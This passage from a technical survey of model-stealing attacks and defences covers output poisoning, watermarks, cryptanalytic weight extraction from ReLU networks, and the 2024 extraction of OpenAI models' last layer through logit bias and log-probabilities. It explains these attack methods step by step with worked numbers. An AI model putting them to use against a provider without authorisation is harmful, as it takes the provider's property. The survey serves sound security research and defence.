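Other defences answer every query but alter the answers to make them poor training data. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, distort the probabilities while keeping the most likely label the same, so honest customers who use only the label notice nothing. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) points out that an attacker who uses only the label isn't affected either.

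Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, went further and allowed the defence to change some labels. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) writes the altered answer as a weighted average of the true probabilities y and a misleading set η:

y′ = (1 − α) · y + α · η

Training moves a copy's weights in the direction that brings its output closer to the answer it is trained on. The defender picks η so that this direction differs as much as possible from the one the true answer would produce. Since the defender can't see the attacker's copy, they have to calculate the directions on a stand-in network.

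Suppose the model's true answer for a photograph is cat 0.659, dog 0.242 and fox 0.099, and η puts all the probability on fox. With α at 0.3, the customer receives cat 0.461, dog 0.169 and fox 0.369. The top label is still cat, but the copy is trained on a fox probability that is much too high. Once α is above about 0.36, the top label becomes fox, which is wrong for honest customers too.

Orekondy and colleagues reported that poisoning raised the attacker's error rate by a factor of up to 85 with minimal impact on honest users. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so for a factor of 85 the undefended copy must have been wrong less than 1.2% of the time. The figure therefore comes from a task that was very easy to copy, and is weak evidence about harder ones.

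*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports how defences affected accuracy for honest users in a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The undefended target was 91.56% accurate. Prediction poisoning left accuracy unchanged at a weak setting and lowered it to 89.45% at a stronger one. Adaptive misinformation, which gives wrong answers mainly to inputs unlike the training data, lowered it to between 91.23% and 85.14%, depending on the setting. Adaptive misinformation is aimed at attackers who send unrelated photographs, but an honest customer with unusual photographs would also get wrong answers.

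*Black-Box Dissector* proposes getting around both defences with an attack that needs only hard labels. An attacker who ignores the probabilities avoids any poisoning that hasn't changed the label. How much protection remains depends on how much worse the copy is without them. In the Knockoff Nets test with 256 classes, the copy lost 16% to 24% of its accuracy. For the BERT models the loss was less than one percentage point, and Juuti and colleagues also found almost no effect on how often their copies agreed with the target. To protect further against hard-label attacks, the defender has to return wrong labels, which honest customers also receive.

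### Making each query cost computing time

A proof-of-work defence makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before the API releases an answer. The puzzle takes much more computation to solve than to check. The defence doesn't alter the answers, so honest users lose no accuracy, but they do spend extra time and electricity.

Requiring an equally hard puzzle for every query is unlikely to stop an attacker. If each puzzle took one second, the 60,000 queries of a Knockoff Nets attack would take an extra 17 hours on one machine. The 392,702 queries for the BERT sentence-pair model would add four and a half days, or just over an hour on 100 machines. Renting that much basic computing would probably cost far less than the $388 in query fees. An honest company with 60,000 product photographs to sort would face the same 17-hour delay.

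The provider could instead set harder puzzles for queries that reveal more about the model. Attackers would then do more work than ordinary customers, but only if the provider can tell which queries are revealing. An attacker whose queries look ordinary would get ordinary puzzles, just as those queries would evade a detector. If the difficulty depends on an account's past queries, the attacker can open more accounts. Setting the same difficulty for every query avoids the problem of multiple accounts, because spreading queries over them doesn't reduce the total work.

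### Proving afterwards that a model is a copy

A watermark lets a model's owner recognise a copy. The owner gives wrong answers to a small random share of queries and records those queries and answers. A copy trained on the answers may memorise some of the mistakes, which an independently trained model would be unlikely to make.

Krishna and colleagues tested watermarking by returning wrong answers to 0.1% of queries, or about 390 for the sentence-pair model. A copy of that model without the watermark gave the planted answers 2.8% of the time. A watermarked copy did so 52.8% of the time after three passes through its training data and 87.2% after ten. Accuracy on the real task hardly changed, at 77.8% without the watermark, 77.3% with it after three passes and 76.8% after ten. For question answering, the watermarked copy repeated only 5.7% of the planted answers exactly after three passes,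 but 74.7% after ten.

The watermark requires giving honest customers one deliberately wrong answer in every 1,000, which would be hard to justify for a medical service. It also doesn't prevent copying, and the owner can check for it only if they can query the suspected copy, so the check can't detect a copy that the attacker keeps private. Krishna and colleagues list ways to remove or hide a watermark, such as training the copy again on answers to different queries, or giving random replies to any query that exactly matches one from the attack. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) also warns that attackers may be able to evade watermark checks.

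Dataset inference tests a suspected copy for traces of the owner's training data and requires no planted mistakes. A network often assigns higher confidence to examples it trained on than to similar new ones, and a copy can inherit some of this difference. The owner measures how far the private training examples lie from the suspected model's class boundaries, and does the same for comparable examples that the owner's model never trained on. The owner then uses a statistical test to decide whether the difference between the two sets of distances is larger than chance would explain.

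This does not affect honest customers, but the evidence is weaker when the owner's data is less private. If the images are public, a rival could train on them independently and produce a model that shows the same gap without having copied anything. As with a watermark, the owner needs access to the suspected model and can detect copying only after it has happened.

### Which results can be compared

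The defences have different drawbacks, and published attack results are a poor guide to which one is worth using. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on copying the behaviour of image classifiers. They sorted the papers into 24 settings by what the attacker knows, based on four kinds of data, three kinds of output and whether the copy has the same design as the target. They argue that two attacks can be compared fairly only if they are in the same setting. The most popular setting had at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the settings had none.

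Several familiar comparisons between attacks overlook differences in what the attacks start with or are meant to do. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts the thousands of queries that Knockoff Nets needs with the millions needed by newer attacks that generate their own images. The numbers are right, but Knockoff Nets starts with a large collection of real photographs, and the newer attacks are designed to work without one. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that copies made by shifting images, as in Papernot's method, are much less accurate than others, but that method was designed mainly to help fool the target classifier.

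Differences in pretraining also make results hard to compare. Juuti and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and explicitly distinguished this from attacks in which both the target and the copy start from pretrained networks. Many later papers don't report which approach they used. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only 18 of the 47 papers reported it for the copy and only 7 for the target. Results on fooling the target with inputs developed on the copy are even harder to compare, because the largest change allowed to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across papers.

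Most of the targets were also easy. Of the 47 papers, 45 used small images of digits or clothing, or the CIFAR-10 photographs, and none used newer designs such as vision transformers. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, while attacks without real images typically took more than 100 queries for every example in the target's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of practitioners in which outsiders could not query most deployed models at all. The second most common answer was that queries were unlimited, and some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000. An attack that needs a million queries is therefore a serious threat to some services but would not work against many others.

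Almost any defence can look good when tested against an attacker who does not know about it. Oliynyk and colleagues call for guidelines like those in research on adversarial examples, where defenders are expected to test against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. Zhao and colleagues describe the range of defences as fragmented and say that practitioners struggle to choose between them, partly because they have to weigh protection against the quality of the service.

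Knockoff Nets is still used as a test attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs it with a ready-made software toolkit and splits each data set, using 60% to train the target and giving 20% to the attacker, whereas the attacker in the 2019 experiment had only unrelated photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues would classify these as different settings, so a higher score in the newer experiment would not show that the attack has improved.

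## Recovering the exact weights of small neural networks

An attacker can calculate the actual weights of some small neural networks, much as the 2016 attacks did for logistic regression, instead of training an imitation. Researchers call this cryptanalytic extraction because it borrows from methods for breaking ciphers. Most of this research concerns networks built from ReLU units.

### Why the output bends

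Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. When a unit switches on or off, the slope changes abruptly. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning its output consists of flat pieces that meet at bends. The bends occur at inputs called critical points, where z is zero for a particular unit.

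A network with one input and one unit shows how much a bend reveals. Suppose the target computes

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 1)

and the attacker knows the form of this function but not the three numbers in it. Queries at 0 and 0.1 both return 0, so the slope there is 0. Queries at 1 and 1.1 return 3 and 3.6, so the slope there is 6. The two straight lines cross at x = 0.5, and a fifth query at that point returns 0, as they predict. The unit therefore switches at 0.5, which means that its bias is −0.5 times its incoming weight.

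The slope of 6 is the product of the incoming weight, 2, and the outgoing weight, 3. Queries cannot determine the two weights separately, because 6 · max(0, x − 0.5) gives the same output as f for every x. The ambiguity is harmless to the attacker for the same reason. "Exact" extraction means recovering the weights exactly, except for such rescaling and the order of the units.

The sign of the incoming weight does matter. In a larger network, other units add to the slope on both sides of the bend, so the attacker sees only that the slope changes by 6. The unit could be on to the right of 0.5 or to the left, since

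3 · max(0, 2x − 1) = 3 · max(0, 1 − 2x) + 6x − 3

and the extra 6x − 3 could come from other units. The attacker has to settle this for every unit, because a wrong sign spoils the recovery of the next layer.

### The 2020 attack

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used bends in a network's output function to extract networks with up to three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). They compare a network to a block cipher, which also alternates secret linear steps with publicly known non-linear ones. Cipher designers plan for attackers who choose the inputs and study the outputs, while network designers mainly want accuracy. The attacker in the paper knows the network's design, can send any numbers as input and receives one output score with 64-bit precision.

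The attack first looks for bends along a random line through the input space. If the slopes at the two ends differ, at least one unit switches in between. The attacker calculates where the two straight pieces would meet and queries that point, as in the example above. If the output differs from the prediction, there is more than one bend, so the attacker halves the line and searches each half.

At each bend, the attacker changes one input at a time and measures how much the slope changes. Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 2 and −4 and an outgoing weight of 3. The slope changes by 6 along the first input and by 12 along the second, so the second weight is twice the size of the first. When the attacker changes both inputs together, the slope changes by 6. It would change by 18 if the weights had the same sign, so their ratio must be 1 : −2. The bias follows because z is zero at the bend.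 The attacker still does not know whether the weights point in the direction (1, −2) or (−1, 2).

Some of the bends come from deeper layers, and the attacker can't tell which at first. But bends from the same first-layer unit give the same weights, while bends from deeper layers rarely give matching results, so the attacker keeps the weights that turn up more than once.

To find a unit's sign, the attacker looks for an input that raises z for that unit and leaves the rest of its layer unchanged. If the output changes, the unit has turned on. This works only if the layers are narrow enough for the attacker to control them from the input. Otherwise the attacker has to try every combination of signs in the layer. This takes a manageable number of queries, but the computation becomes unmanageable as the layer gets wider. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256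 has more than 10⁷⁷.

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat them as the inputs to a network with one fewer layer. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. The attacker has less control over these new inputs, because they are never negative and on average about half are zero. The attacker can't recover a weight while its input is zero, so each bend reveals only some of a unit's weights, and the attacker has to combine results from several bends. The final layer has no ReLU units, so the attacker can recover it by solving linear equations.

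The largest network in the experiments recognised handwritten digits and had 100,480 parameters, with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The attack took about 3 million queries (2²¹·⁵) and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most about 2⁻²⁵, or 0.00000003. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues on a network of the same design used 1.2 million queries and had a worst-case error of about 34. The deeper networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted were much smaller. One with two hidden layers had 4,020 parameters, and one with three had 1,110.

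### Faster sign recovery and deeper networks

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023), presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2024, removed the need to try every combination of signs. The attack runs in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows as a fixed power of the network's size, not exponentially.

Their main method starts at a bend and nudges the input in the direction that changes the chosen unit most, then in the opposite direction. The unit passes the change along on only one side of the bend, so it is usually on where the output changes more. Other units also affect the output and can make the test fail. If the chosen unit adds 1 to the output and the others add 0.5, the output changes by 1.5 on the side where the unit is on and 0.5 on the other. If the others subtract 0.8, the changes are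 0.2 and 0.8, and the attacker picks the wrong side. The method therefore repeats the test at 200 bends and takes a majority vote.

The team tested this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.25 million parameters, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The vote got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong, but all 10 votes were close, so those signs were marked for further testing. With quicker methods for the first two layers and the last, finding all the signs takes about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. But Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered only the signs and assumed the attacker already had the rest of the weights.

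*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* found that this assumption hid the main bottleneck, which was recovering the weights up to sign. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, 36 hours of computing recovered only 6 of the 16 units in the fourth layer and none in the eighth, even with all the earlier layers supplied.

In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) identified two reasons the original method failed on deep layers. Bends in these layers often provide too few independent equations to determine a unit's weights, in which case the method returned wrong values. The method could also mistake bends from deeper layers for those of the layer under attack. After correcting both faults, the team carried out the first complete extraction of networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight units. With 16 units per layer, the attack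 stopped at the seventh layer.

For the eight-unit network trained on handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.68% of the weights that could affect the output, but the copy was accurate to within 0.003% on only 75% of inputs. Most of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract, but a single missing weight in a deeper layer can affect many inputs. An attacker can't find some of these deeper weights by sending more queries. A weight between two units matters only when both are on, so if the earlier unit is off at every bend of the later one, the weight can't be recovered from those bends.

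### Extraction from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure the slope of a score, but they can measure the slope of the boundary between two classes, which also bends. Suppose a classifier with inputs x and y answers "cat" when y is greater than 3 · max(0, 2x − 1), and "dog" otherwise. The boundary is flat until x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. The attacker can find the boundary at any x by trying different values of y, so they can follow it to the corner and measure the slope on each side. This gives the same information as the scores did.

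The first attack to use this idea, published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, still had to try every combination of signs and worked on networks with at most four hidden units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), presented at Eurocrypt in 2025, describes an attack that avoids this search. From a corner, the attack follows the boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer switches and bends it again. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the chosen unit is on, because more of the change reaches the later layers. The attack repeats the test at 100 to 1,000 corners or more, depending on the layer, and takes a majority vote.

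They report extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 units in four hidden layers. However, an outsider could not have done this with the same program, because it attacked each layer as if the earlier ones had been recovered perfectly and used the model's internals to calculate the angles of the boundary. It also skipped sorting corners by unit, which would have taken weeks. The experiment is good evidence that the individual steps work, but not that an attacker could combine them. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made the extraction several orders of magnitude faster by replacing the sorting step.

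*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone, with no access to their internals. The attack finds the signs by comparing the angles at corners it has already collected, so this step needs no further queries. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the target on 98.5% to 100% of random-noise inputs. The attack missed units that were on for no more than 1% of such inputs. Some of those units may be on more often for real images, so agreement on images could be lower.

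### The distance to deployed models

Deeper networks and less informative answers have made complete extraction far more expensive. The table covers attacks that ran from start to finish using only queries. The last column again uses Amazon's 2016 price per prediction.

| Attack | Answers | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Scores | 1 of 128 units | 100,480 | 3 million | $300 |
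| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Scores | 8 of 8 units | about 6,800 | 300 million | $30,000 |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Labels | 4 of 16 units | about 13,500 | 5.3 billion | $530,000 |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Labels | 6 of 16 units | about 14,100 | 106 billion | $10.6 million |

The last attack would take more than 300 years if the attacker sent one query at a time and each query took a tenth of a second. Training a digit classifier of that size costs almost nothing.

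Depth may also be a more basic obstacle. The same team argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack until the attacker recovers its weights. Finding inputs that switch such a unit off becomes exponentially harder with depth. Ito and colleagues describe a workaround in which the attacker infers the missing weights from bends in the next layer.

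All these attacks need high numerical precision, because small errors grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 attack, an error of about one part in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov added a step to correct these errors, but Liu and colleagues still name rounding errors as the main limit on their complete attack. The attacker must also send inputs that differ by tiny amounts, and Liu and colleagues searched values from −1,000 to 1,000. An API that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, would not allow such queries.

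According to the 2020 paper, adding noise to the output or returning only labels would probably defeat its attack easily. Returning only labels no longer rules out extraction, but it makes extraction very resource-intensive. Kurian and Aysu have proposed a defence that changes how the owner trains the network, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack on that defence.

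These attacks also depend on the activation function, the rule that turns z into a unit's output. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to PReLU units, which multiply negative values by a learned number instead of setting them to zero and so still produce a bend. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid produce no bends, so the methods described here do not work on the many large language models that use smooth functions. Other algebraic attacks may still work, and researchers have already published work on networks with smooth activation functions and on softmax attention, a central operation in language models.

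Even the million-parameter networks in these experiments don't represent commercial models well. The one that Canales-Martínez and colleagues used classified 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the best model at the time scored 99.5%. Large language models have billions of parameters and take text as input, so an attacker can't change a word by a millionth to see how the output changes. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed text and transformers, the usual design for language models, as open problems. In 2024, researchers did recover exact weights from commercial language models, but only from a single layer and with a method that does not use bends.

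## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI and Google language models in 2024

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the first attack to recover exact weights from commercial language models. The attack works backwards from the end of the network and needs little more than linear algebra. It extracted the whole last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20 and found the width of that layer in three more. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but the paper reports results only for OpenAI's models, the only commercial ones the researchers had advance permission to attack.

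### How the scores reveal the hidden size

A language model turns a prompt into a hidden vector, a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary, to produce one logit per token. The hidden size h is much smaller than the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Many companies keep h secret, partly because it roughly indicates the size of the whole model.

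A toy model with five tokens and h = 2 shows how the logits give h away.

| Token | Weights | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| b | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| c | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| d | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| e | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns. The third of these columns is the second minus the first. The logits for any fourth prompt would also be a mixture of the first two, because its hidden vector has to be a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1).

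Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, counts the independent directions in a table of numbers and measures how strong each one is. For these three columns, the singular values are 9.49, 4.47 and 0. Two are above zero, so h is 2, and adding more prompts would never produce a third nonzero value. In a real model, rounding errors make the remaining values tiny instead of exactly zero. An error of 0.01 in one of the toy logits would raise the third value to 0.01 at most. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. The attacker needs more than h prompts because n prompts can reveal at most n directions.

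In tests on six open models, the method found the hidden size to within one dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden vectors span only 757 dimensions at its default precision.

### What stays unknown about the weights

The same logits also partly reveal W. In the toy model, the attacker could use the first two columns of logits as the weights of the last layer. Prompt 3 would then need the hidden vector (−1, 1) instead of (2, −1), but its five logits would be the same. The stolen layer equals W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix G. The logits don't reveal G, because a network that mixed its hidden numbers differently and had a matching last layer would produce the same logits. For a LLaMA model with h = 4,096, W has 131 million weights and G has 16.8 million unknown entries.

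Most real models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the hidden vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who finds the ellipsoid's exact shape knows W up to a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. The rotation remains unknown because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, recovered W up to a rotation almost perfectly for a toy model with h = 64.

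The calculation is far too slow for commercial models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimate that the computing time grows with the sixth power of h. They fitted the ellipsoid of a model with a million parameters and h = 64. Fitting one for a model with h = 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much computation.

The attack also can't continue below the last layer, because the lower layers include non-linear steps, so the counting argument no longer applies. Khilar adds that in a toy network whose inputs varied in only eight directions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one lower matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them.

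### Rebuilding the scores from log-probabilities and biases

No commercial API returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the model added to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. Customers used the bias to make particular words more or less likely, but an attacker could use it to push any token into the top five and read its log-probability.

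Suppose the toy model's API shows the top two tokens. On prompt 1, c has the highest logit (3) and d the lowest (0). The attacker adds a bias of 10 to d, and the API returns −0.0015 for d and −7.0015 for c. Subtracting one from the other and correcting for the bias gives the gap between the original logits:

z_c − z_d = −7.0015 − (−0.0015) + 10 = 3

With five visible tokens, each query compares four new tokens to a fixed reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who only wants to know the hidden dimension h needs far fewer queries, because slightly more than h tokens are enough to determine it.

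Carlini and colleagues also worked out attacks on APIs that return less.

| What the API returns | Biases allowed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | −100 to 100 | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only | 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| The chosen token only | Any within a fixed range | 3.7 | 18.0 |

In the second case, the attacker lowers one token's logit by 1 and watches the top token's probability. Lowering b in the toy model raises the probability of c from 0.592 to 0.687, from which the attacker can calculate that b had a probability of 0.218. In the third case, the attacker raises the bias on d until the model outputs d instead of c. The output switches at a bias of 3, the gap between their logits. Binary search finds such a gap in about ten queries, and testing several tokens at once cuts this to 3.7.

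### Results on OpenAI's models

The team attacked five models that OpenAI was offering on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Queries to find it (upper limit) | Cost | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
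| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The paper's abstract puts the cost of recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo at under $2,000, but this applies to the instruct version. The chat version would have cost four times as much.

The team extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage. They checked the result by using the real weights to find the G that best aligned the extracted layer with the real one, then measuring the remaining difference. The typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised layer in the tests on open models. An attacker without the real weights could not do this alignment.

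Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, which can't produce text without the rest of the model. A rival who wants the model's abilities would do better to train their own model on its answers. The attack matters mainly because it worked on commercial products, unlike the earlier exact attacks on neural networks.

### The parallel discovery

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and published it the same month in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would have inflated the count. From this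 they inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, like most known models of that width.

The guess is less certain than the measurement because OpenAI did not always choose powers of two. The hidden size of babbage-002, for example, is 1,536. A hidden size of 4,608, which is, like 1,536, a multiple of 512, would fit the measured range without assuming that any outputs were corrupted.

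Finlayson and colleagues focused more on how customers could use the method. The set of logits that a model can produce depends on its last layer, so this set works as a signature. In tests on versions of a small open model saved at different points in its training, an output fitted only the version that produced it. A customer could use this to detect unannounced changes. If the logits change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has probably retrained all of it. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, although slight retraining would hide this.

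Finlayson and colleagues saw the leak as a feature that providers might want to keep. They argued that knowing the hidden dimension h doesn't help a competitor build a better model. But an attacker who has mapped the space of possible outputs can rebuild each new full output from about 800 queries instead of 25,000. Finlayson and colleagues replied that this only speeds up known threats. One of those threats, the recovery of hidden prompts from log-probabilities, has since become more serious. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the same low-dimensional structure to raise the success rate in one test from 17% to 60%.

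### What Google and OpenAI changed

Carlini and colleagues describe the attack's history in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had the basic idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working attack in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The team deleted the data it had taken from OpenAI's models. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

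Both companies restricted using biases and log-probabilities together. At OpenAI, a bias still affects which token the model chooses, but the API now reports log-probabilities calculated before the bias is applied. In the toy example, a bias of 10 on d would still make the model output d, but the top two tokens listed would remain c and b. A user in the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* noticed that the API now showed the top 20 tokens instead of the top five. OpenAI was returning more log-probabilities than before, but customers could no longer choose which tokens they were for.

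This stopped the cheaper attack, but the slower one that uses only the chosen token still worked. It needs 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, which would have raised the cost of extracting ada's last layer from $4 to roughly $60. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues still counted OpenAI's API among those that let customers work out the log-probability of any token. Removing the logit bias altogether is a stronger defence, and in 2024 they knew of no way to recover full outputs without the bias.

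A provider could also add noise to the logits, but simple noise offers little protection. Khilar's toy attack still found the right hidden size when the noise was as large as the logits. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, note that an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the answers. In their tests, about 40 repeats were enough to undermine independent noise. They propose calculating the noise from the hidden vector and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise and averaging doesn't remove it. Carlini and colleagues instead suggest adding extra weak directions to the last layer as a decoy. They used this to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

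### What honest users lost

The old behaviour had been useful for classification because a developer could ask the model to sort a text into one of five categories, put a bias of 100 on the five labels and read off a probability for each. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that code relying on this had worked a month earlier and no longer did. The API now shows no probability for a label outside the top 20. In the thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a user asked for the same function for newspaper categories such as "Arts" and "Sports". Another user answered that, as far as they knew, OpenAI was deliberately preventing this to protect its models from theft.

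Customers who use logit bias only to steer the output lost less. OpenAI's current help page still lists biases from −100 to 100 for supported models, with examples such as discouraging the word "pot" so that the model might write "saucepan" instead. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes how a developer can adapt a model to a new task by adding the same biases at every step, without changing any weights. This method only works on services that accept biases. Developers who use Google's Gemini API have asked for the option in a thread called *We need a logit_bias parameter*, and a reply promised to pass the request to the product team.

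The API restrictions also made it harder for outside auditors to use the signature test to detect unannounced model changes. The test needs full outputs, which are now much more expensive to collect from APIs that allow logit biases and cannot be collected with the 2024 methods from APIs that do not.

### What later attacks have recovered

The 20 log-probabilities that some services still return reveal details unrelated to the hidden size. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. All the log-probabilities in an answer differ from the logits by the same constant, so the team searched for a constant that turns them all into numbers a given format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. *What do your logits know?*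 (2026) reports that the top 20 logits also allow better-than-chance guesses about features of the input that the user didn't ask about.

Rounding can even reveal the common offset of the logits, which cannot be recovered from probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, assume an API that accepts biases and returns only the chosen token. Their method relies on 32-bit floating-point numbers being spaced twice as far apart just above 32 as just below it. For example, two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 have the same probabilities as two with 29.875 and 27.875. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second's. In the first pair, both totals round to exactly 32, and the first token can win the tie. In the second pair, both totals are just under 32, where the spacing is fine enough to preserve the slight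 excess, so the second token wins.

An attacker can recover two logits exactly with at most 52 such queries, if the attacker knows their approximate values and the service does its arithmetic in the expected way. Chen and Gong used the method to extract the last layer of a small model, with 512 tokens and h = 64, from chosen tokens alone. They tested it on open models, not on a commercial API. A provider can hide the offset by subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias. Customers can still use biases, but this doesn't hide the differences between logits.

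Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimate the hidden size without logit bias, using only the log-probability of each token the model outputs. They write prompts in unlikely mixtures of characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, so that many next tokens are plausible. They send each prompt up to a million times, keep the tokens that appear for every prompt in a large group, and count singular values as before.

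On 32 open models, the estimates of hidden size were off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues found the exact hidden size for between $1 and $800. Ellis and colleagues also estimated the number of layers and the total parameter count from how long a model takes to respond to long prompts. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, these estimates were off by about 50% on average even when the hidden size was known. The timing measurements need only about 10 million tokens, and a provider can't block them by returning fewer log-probabilities.

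## The distillation campaigns against Claude and other US models, 2024 to 2026

Since early 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have accused Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling their language models on a large scale. Academic researchers published the methods and results of the earlier attacks, but nearly all the figures on these campaigns come from the targeted companies.

### Training on probabilities and training on text

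Distillation teaches the copy to predict what the target would write next. Suppose that at some point in an answer the target gives token i a probability of pᵢ, and the copy gives it qᵢ. If the attacker can see all the target's probabilities, training adjusts the copy's weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

added up over every position in the text. The loss is lowest when the copy's probabilities match the target's. An attacker with only the text sees which token t the target chose, and the loss at that position becomes

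L = −ln qₜ

The table works this out for a toy vocabulary of three words.

| Next word | Target's probability (p) | Copy's probability (q) | −ln q |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| but | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| and | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

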